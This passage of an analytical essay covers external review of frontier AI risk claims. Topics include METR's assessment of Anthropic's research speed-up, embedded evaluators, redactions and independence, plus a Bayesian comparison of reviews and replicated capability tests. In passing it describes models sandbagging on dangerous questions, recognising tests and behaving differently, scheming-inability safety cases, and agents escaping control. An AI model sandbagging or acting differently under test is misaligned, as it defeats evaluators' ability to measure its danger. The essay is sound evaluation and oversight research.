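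A few high scores in late 2025 could have reflected a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Brinsa reports that scores from newer, unreleased models, which outsiders could not have seen, made a lasting change more plausible. METR also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could date the unreleased ones. But Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 may still make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

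Staff estimates were far higher. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It need not contradict the lower figure, because much of AI research consists of waiting for training runs to finish. If a share s of the work becomes 12 times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

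1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

which equals 2 when s is about 55%. The employees could therefore be right about their own tasks even if the company's research only doubled in speed. Interviews helped METR distinguish these possibilities. One researcher explained that people had once skipped experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now tried many more ideas.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but this was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the figure. Reviewers with deep access can learn nearly everything a company knows and still be unable to settle a question, because the company may not know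 the answer either.

### How close Anthropic was to its threshold

The sharpest disagreement concerned Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

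The threshold appears to be a doubling of research speed. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. As it approached the threshold, models were scoring so close to the maximum that the tests were losing the ability to register further improvement.

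The private version of the report was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

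METR was right about this. A developer whose model solved 59 of 100 tasks could truthfully report a score below 60, but readers would most need to know how close to 60 it was. With a margin of error of several points, the model's true score could easily be 60 or higher.

METR could calculate the 1.97 from the private report without the eleven weeks of further access, although that access may have affected how much METR trusted the result. For claims close to a threshold, giving reviewers the unrounded figures may therefore be one of the easiest improvements a developer can make.

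METR's later estimate does not establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October. METR found that progress was about twice as fast as in an earlier period, whereas Anthropic's public claim compares the present pace with what it would be without AI. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace had tripled, the same calculation gives about 2.1. Both figures would be higher after accounting for the help AI was already giving in the earlier period. These estimates are rough, but AI's effect could be above or below two depending on assumptions that METR could not rule out.

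METR accepted that the risk was low or very low in May, October and November, whether it had one report or eleven weeks of data. No one appears to have shown that these conclusions were wrong, and Anthropic may have been right each time. But a reviewer who always accepted the company's final conclusion would have the same record, so it would take a case in which Anthropic was wrong to show how METR would handle one. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's arguments are better evidence that it was willing to disagree.

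### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started receiving this access. The company said it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

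The team consists of six METR researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

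Embedding a reviewer with the developer should help uncover evidence that METR wouldn't have known to request. Someone in the office may hear that a training run failed or that the staff distrust a particular test, which a reviewer working from a list of documents might miss. For a worst-case estimate, an embedded reviewer might learn that the developer tried five training methods and reported only one. They could also follow the experiment as it happened and suggest another run before the team disbanded.

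Anthropic gave up its right to block publication under these terms. It can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, without disclosing the redacted material.

Anthropic still controls this access, and seeing a company's tools doesn't guarantee a budget for running experiments on them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If only six people can see how METR reached a conclusion, a second team can't easily check it without a test it can run itself.

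### Publication rights and payment

The next table compares what METR received under several arrangements with what the developer could do to the published text.

| Arrangement | What METR received | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | Draft paper, data descriptions, o4-mini rollouts | Review and approval |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto, and redaction of any part |
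| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal report, unreleased models' scores, training metrics, interviews | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Redaction in preset categories, no veto |

Anthropic did not edit most heavily where it had the most formal power. It could have vetoed the misalignment review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. No veto was listed for the acceleration assessment, yet Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, probably because that document contained many more of the company's secrets.

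Even an unused veto can also affect a report, because reviewers may leave out whatever they expect the company to refuse. METR admitted to a milder form of this in its report on the Hugging Face attack. Giving up the veto should reduce the pressure to leave things out, but METR still needs an invitation for its next review.

In its assessment, METR could at least show readers where the redactions mattered, using a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Such disclosures help readers judge how much trust the published argument requires, which they could not do from the redactions alone.

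METR reports that the companies it works with have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It accepted free credits but no fee for the Hugging Face investigation. Credits don't enrich the reviewers as a fee might, but they could still create some dependence, because losing them would make METR's other research harder too. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team that works on Anthropic's laptops and internal tools will find it hard to avoid operational dependence completely.

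### For and against confidentiality

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because malicious actors could use part of it and other parts, such as information about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping some details confidential. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing the methods that made Anthropic faster could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. Publishing full instructions for a malicious fine-tuning experiment would raise a similar problem. Confidentiality also makes developers more willing to share. Without it, METR might have received much less evidence, leaving the public with neither the evidence nor METR's assessment of it.

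But a company that wants to protect its lead could also give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This is more troubling because, according to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Who reads the evidence matters more when it is ambiguous, because a second reader may well reach a different conclusion, as analysts in the SCORE project often did when they worked from the same data.

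Instead of publishing everything, Anthropic could let a second outside team read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and reach its own conclusion before seeing METR's. That would protect Anthropic's secrets and still show whether the conclusion depends on who reviews the evidence. Anthropic already works with more than one evaluator, so it would not need a new kind of arrangement.

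But the second team would have to be independent of the first, and some critics doubt that METR is independent enough even of Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for financial auditors.

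Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that it would give up its veto, so the critique partly predates the terms. Its point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove its examiners. The effect of social ties is harder to assess. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which suggests that friendship doesn't dictate its findings. Friendship may still affect which doubts METR pursues or how it words them, and readers are unlikely to notice because most of the key evidence is hidden.

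### What the coming audit duties require

The new audit duties seem to require review and leave reruns optional. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic says companies pledged under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor could presumably meet either requirement by examining records and procedures, without training or testing a model. The European Commission has a stronger power under the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has let it evaluate general-purpose models itself and request access to them through their programming interfaces or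 other technical means, including source code. That access could support a partial rerun or even an independent attempt, but the Act lets the Commission decide whether to do either.

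## How much each check should change belief in a worst-case estimate

An auditor who reads a developer's records and a team that repeats the developer's test may both report finding nothing wrong. Either report is reassuring only to the extent that it would be less likely if the model were dangerous than if it were safe.

### What a success and a failure establish

One genuine success, which outsiders can confirm from the logs, is enough to show that a model can cross a capability threshold, but showing that it can't would mean ruling out every untried method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

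Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a reproduced success should change belief far more than a lack of harmful behavior on a fixed list of prompts. If a testing procedure has a 2% chance of producing a false success, one reproduced success can multiply the odds that the model has the ability by about 50. Finding nothing harmful on a fixed list hardly changes the odds, however long the list, because a rare ability would seldom show up there anyway.

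The asymmetry applies to claims about what a model can do at all, but when the claim is about how often it does something, a clean result can be the stronger evidence. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and a tester tries 520 prompts. A 1% rate would produce about five harmful replies on average, so seeing none favours the 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. A worst-case estimate is a claim about what a model can do, so a clean result of this kind does little to support it.

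A failed attempt is informative if the testers had a good chance of succeeding. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. A single failure then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each step depends on the last. By that rule, OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss for biology was closer to one trial than to 108, the number of questions in ProtocolQA.

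### A worked example

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much each check should change belief. The figures below are assumptions, although the 30% of errors that reviewers are assumed to catch is close to what medical journals found when they planted errors in manuscripts.

Suppose an attacker could get 200 of 1,000 models across the threshold. Call those 200 dangerous and the other 800 safe. Before any test, an informed person would give each model a 20% chance of being dangerous. Each developer then tests its model. The test misses half of the dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, so 100 dangerous models and all 800 safe ones get a "below threshold" result. A model with this result has a 100/900, or 11.1%, chance of being dangerous.

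The same calculation is often easier in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if dangerous ÷ chance of the evidence if safe)

Before the test, the odds that the model is dangerous are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A "below threshold" result has a 50% chance if the model is dangerous and a 100% chance if it is safe, so the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is again a probability of 11.1%.

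One more check could be a review in which reviewers object to 30% of the studies that missed a dangerous model and, wrongly, to 10% of the sound ones. It could also be a second team's test that, like the first, misses half of all dangerous models. The second test's misses may be independent of the first's, or it may miss 80% of the models that the first test missed. In the last case in the table, reviewers advise the developer before the test, and their advice cuts the test's miss rate from 50% to 40%.

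| Evidence | Dangerous models not caught | Safe models still cleared | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test alone | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
| Test, then a clean review | 70 | 720 | 8.9% |
| Test, then a second negative test with independent misses | 50 | 800 | 5.9% |
| Test, then a second negative test that misses 80% of what the first missed | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |
| A single test, improved by reviewers' advice | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |

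If the two teams' misses are independent, the second test is clearly worth more than the review. But if the teams mostly miss the same things, a negative result from the second test is worth about as much as a clean review, although the test may have cost a hundred times more. The two are worth the same when the second test misses 78% of what the first missed (0.7 ÷ 0.9).

The checks differ more when they find something. Reviewers object to 30 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so an objection raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 11.1% to 27%. Someone then has to investigate whether the objection matters. The second team catches only 20 dangerous models if it shares the first team's blind spots, but it demonstrates the danger in each of them and delays no safe model.

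Advice given before the test has the same advantage. The improved test catches 20 additional dangerous models because they now score above the threshold, and nobody has to argue about whether a criticism was fair. This may be the main value of reviews like METR's review of gpt-oss, which asked for training data that resembled ProtocolQA. Advice only helps if the developer follows it, and nobody knows how much METR's request lowered OpenAI's chance of missing a dangerous model.

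When reviewers improve a test and later approve its result, their approval should count for less than a new reviewer's. The developer has already fixed the faults these reviewers could see, and they would overlook most of the remaining ones again. Applying the full effect of both the improvements and the approval would count the review twice and give 7.2%.

### Where the 80% could come from

Two teams that work separately can have a shared miss rate of 80% for at least two ordinary reasons, although that figure may look pessimistic.

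A faithful replication repeats any weakness in the developer's recipe. If weak recipes cause 80% of the developer's misses and accidents cause the rest, the replication will repeat at least 80% of those misses. A faithful replication is therefore most useful when accidents are the main worry.

Teams that use their own methods can still tend to miss the same models. Suppose half of the dangerous models are easy, so that any competent team misses only 10% of them, and the other half are hard, so that any team misses 90%. Each team misses half overall. But 90% of the models the first team misses are hard, so a second team, even one that has had no contact with the first, will miss 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the models the first team missed.

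Software engineers observed this effect in the 1980s. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same missile-defence program without discussing it with one another. They ran all the programs on a million random cases. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, but at least two failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases.

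Many of the students made the same subtle mistakes. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson warn that the result comes from one small problem and does not mean that multiple versions are useless. Still, working separately did not make the students' errors independent, and a difficult elicitation problem could mislead two expert teams in the same way.

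### Which conclusions are fragile

The 20% prior is the easiest figure to dispute. If the prior is 5%, the chance of danger is 2.6% after the developer's test alone, and adding either a clean review or an independent second test lowers it to 2.0% or 1.3%, respectively. If the prior is 50%, the figures are 33%, 28% and 20%. The prior largely determines the final probability of danger, but it doesn't affect the ranking of the checks, because each check multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the prior. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can therefore still agree on which check is more informative.

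The ranking depends on how good the reviewers are. If they caught 60% of the misses instead of 30%, a clean review would lower the chance of a miss to 5.3%, slightly below the chance after the independent second test. If they still caught 30% but also objected to 30% of sound studies, the chance would stay at 11.1% because their approval would carry no information. The claim that replication beats review is therefore much less secure than the claim that shared blind spots reduce the value of replication.

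### How philosophers weigh agreement between tests

Scientists often say that a result is more believable when several different methods produce it. Philosophers call such a result robust, but they have found it hard to say when agreement between methods should make us believe it more.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two kinds of independence that people often confuse. Methods can rely on different materials and theories, as light and electron microscopes do. They can also be independent in probability, which for capability tests means that, among dangerous models, one team is just as likely to miss the danger whether or not the other team misses it. Only this second kind justifies multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 in the example, and Stegenga and Menon argue that researchers can seldom be sure they have it.

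One of their cases is the mesosome, a structure that biologists thought they had discovered inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. They saw it under both light and electron microscopes, and in cells preserved in several different ways. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact of a preparation technique the studies shared. Similarly, if outsiders run four different tests on a model that the developer has fine-tuned, a flaw in the fine-tuning could affect all four results.

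A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it depends on one step. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacteria into another. Critics correctly pointed out that all six depended on the same purification, which might have left traces of protein, but Avery's conclusion was still correct.

The type of dependence between sources matters as well as the amount. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes between sources that share evidence, sources that share a background, and sources that have talked to each other. A reanalysis shares the developer's data, and an independent attempt by former employees may share the developer's ways of thinking. The paper also reports that people tend to overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, which suggests that readers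 will give too much credit to several outside analyses of the same rollouts.

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, describes discounting incomplete evidence by raising its factor to a power between 0 and 1. The same method can discount a dependent check. An independent second test multiplies the odds by 0.5, and the test with shared blind spots multiplies them by 0.8. Since 0.8 is about 0.5 to the power of 0.32, it provides about a third as much evidence as an independent test. Someone still has to choose the power by judging how much the tests have in common.

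Two pieces of evidence can each support a claim but together lower confidence in it. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from one town. Blond hair at the scene would, on its own, raise the chance that the murderer is from that town to 60%, and so would type A blood. But if 20% of the suspects from the town have both features, compared with 40% of the others, the two clues together lower the chance to 33%. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found a similar effect in a mathematical model of software safety, where adding a second, wholly favourable argument sometimes reduced confidence in the claim. In a more typical case, the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. They took no position on whether such reductions in confidence occur in practice. One might occur with an AI model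 if it got reassuringly low scores on two unrelated tests, but failed only the dangerous questions in each. Together the results would suggest that the model was sandbagging.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, thinks useful variety should be defined by elimination rather than probabilistic independence, so that a second test adds something if it rules out a rival explanation of the first result. This is probably the most practical advice for choosing a second test. If the developer's model scored 41 and the most likely rival explanation is a weak harness, the second team should spend its money on a better harness, even if it keeps everything else the same.

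Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security. Strength is how strongly a result supports a conclusion if the assumptions behind it are correct, and security is how well that support would survive if one of them failed. Reviewers can make the developer's score of 41 more secure by checking the assumptions behind it. An independent attempt can provide backup evidence that does not depend on those assumptions.

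### The objection that nobody knows these numbers

Experienced reviewers have chosen not to put numbers on their conclusions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. It examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers considered using Bayesian measures but reported verbal grades instead. They explained that the probabilities would have been highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence overlapped, and that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. They judged that the results gave "moderate confirmation" that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that mattered in real use.

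This is a good reason not to publish a figure like 8.9% as if it were a finding. But anyone who decides whether to release a model acts on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues about risk in general that when people cannot avoid a choice, they have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. Verbal grades also don't show how much to discount two "moderate" results that share a blind spot, which should not add up to a "strong" one.

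Positive controls, which Kaur recommends, could also make some of the numbers less of a guess. This means trying the procedure on a model known to have the ability and counting how often the procedure finds it. A developer could take models it already classifies as High, train them to hide the ability, and see how often a separate team recovers it. If two teams worked on the same controls, they would also learn how often they both miss the same ones.

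Such estimates would be rough at first. If the first team missed ten controls and the second team missed eight of those ten, the shared miss rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The second test would be as good as an independent one if the rate were 44%, but nearly worthless if it were 97%. Kaur adds that a model which recognises a test may behave differently from the control, so the control would make the procedure look better than it is.

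### How much certainty an irreversible release needs

The acceptable chance of danger depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Let L be the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one. In Kaur's decision rule, a developer should release only if the odds of danger are at most 1/L. The developer's test alone leaves odds of 1 to 8, so it justifies release if L is 8 or less. A clean review raises that limit to about 10, and a clean independent second test raises it to 16. Neither check would change the decision if L is 5, because the developer's test already justifies release, or if L is 50, because the odds of danger would still be too high after a clean result.

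Publishing weights raises L because nobody can take them back. A company that discovers a danger in a model on its own servers can restrict it within days, while published weights remain available for years. A developer that delays publication can still publish later. How much this permanence raises L depends on the harm. If damage builds up steadily, ten years of access is about 120 times as bad as one month. If the fear is a single catastrophe in the first week, being able to withdraw the model later would not help.

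The prior also depends on whether the release can be reversed. For a hosted model, it only has to cover the chance that today's attackers could get the model across the threshold before the company notices. If the weights are published, the 20% has to cover every attacker and every new method for as long as people use the model. Barnett and Thiergart add that attackers who have the weights are in nearly the same position as the evaluators, who can no longer rely on having tools that attackers lack.

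L is lower if defenders and researchers need the model, because delay then harms them. It is also lower if attackers can already download something similar, as OpenAI argued about gpt-oss, because a mistaken release then does less additional harm. Even so, L could easily be large. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay.

With L at 100, the chance of danger has to fall to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes five negative tests, including the developer's, if their misses are independent. If each new test misses 80% of the dangerous models that all the earlier tests missed, it takes 13. If every available method would miss the same 20 of the 200 dangerous models, no number of tests is enough, because the chance can never fall below 20/820, or 2.4%. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification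 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish extremely high reliability in software that lives depend on, and that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

When the estimated risk is very low, reviewing the argument behind it can be more useful than further testing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a risk estimate holds only if the calculation behind it is sound. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of danger is 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is worthless, in which case the chance of danger returns to an earlier estimate of 20%. The overall chance of danger is then about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. More testing that halved the 0.1% would barely change the total, but a review that halved the chance of a flaw would lower the total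 to about 0.6%.

A large margin below the threshold can also provide more certainty than a second test. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that claims of inability are conservative only if the margin is large, since later improvements in tools may make a model more dangerous. Suppose the developer's model had scored under 20 instead of 41, and that 5% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones score that low. That result alone would leave a 2.4% chance that the model is dangerous, less than half the chance that remains after two independent negative tests in the example. OpenAI could not claim such a margin for gpt-oss in biology, since even o3, the model it was compared with, was close to High.
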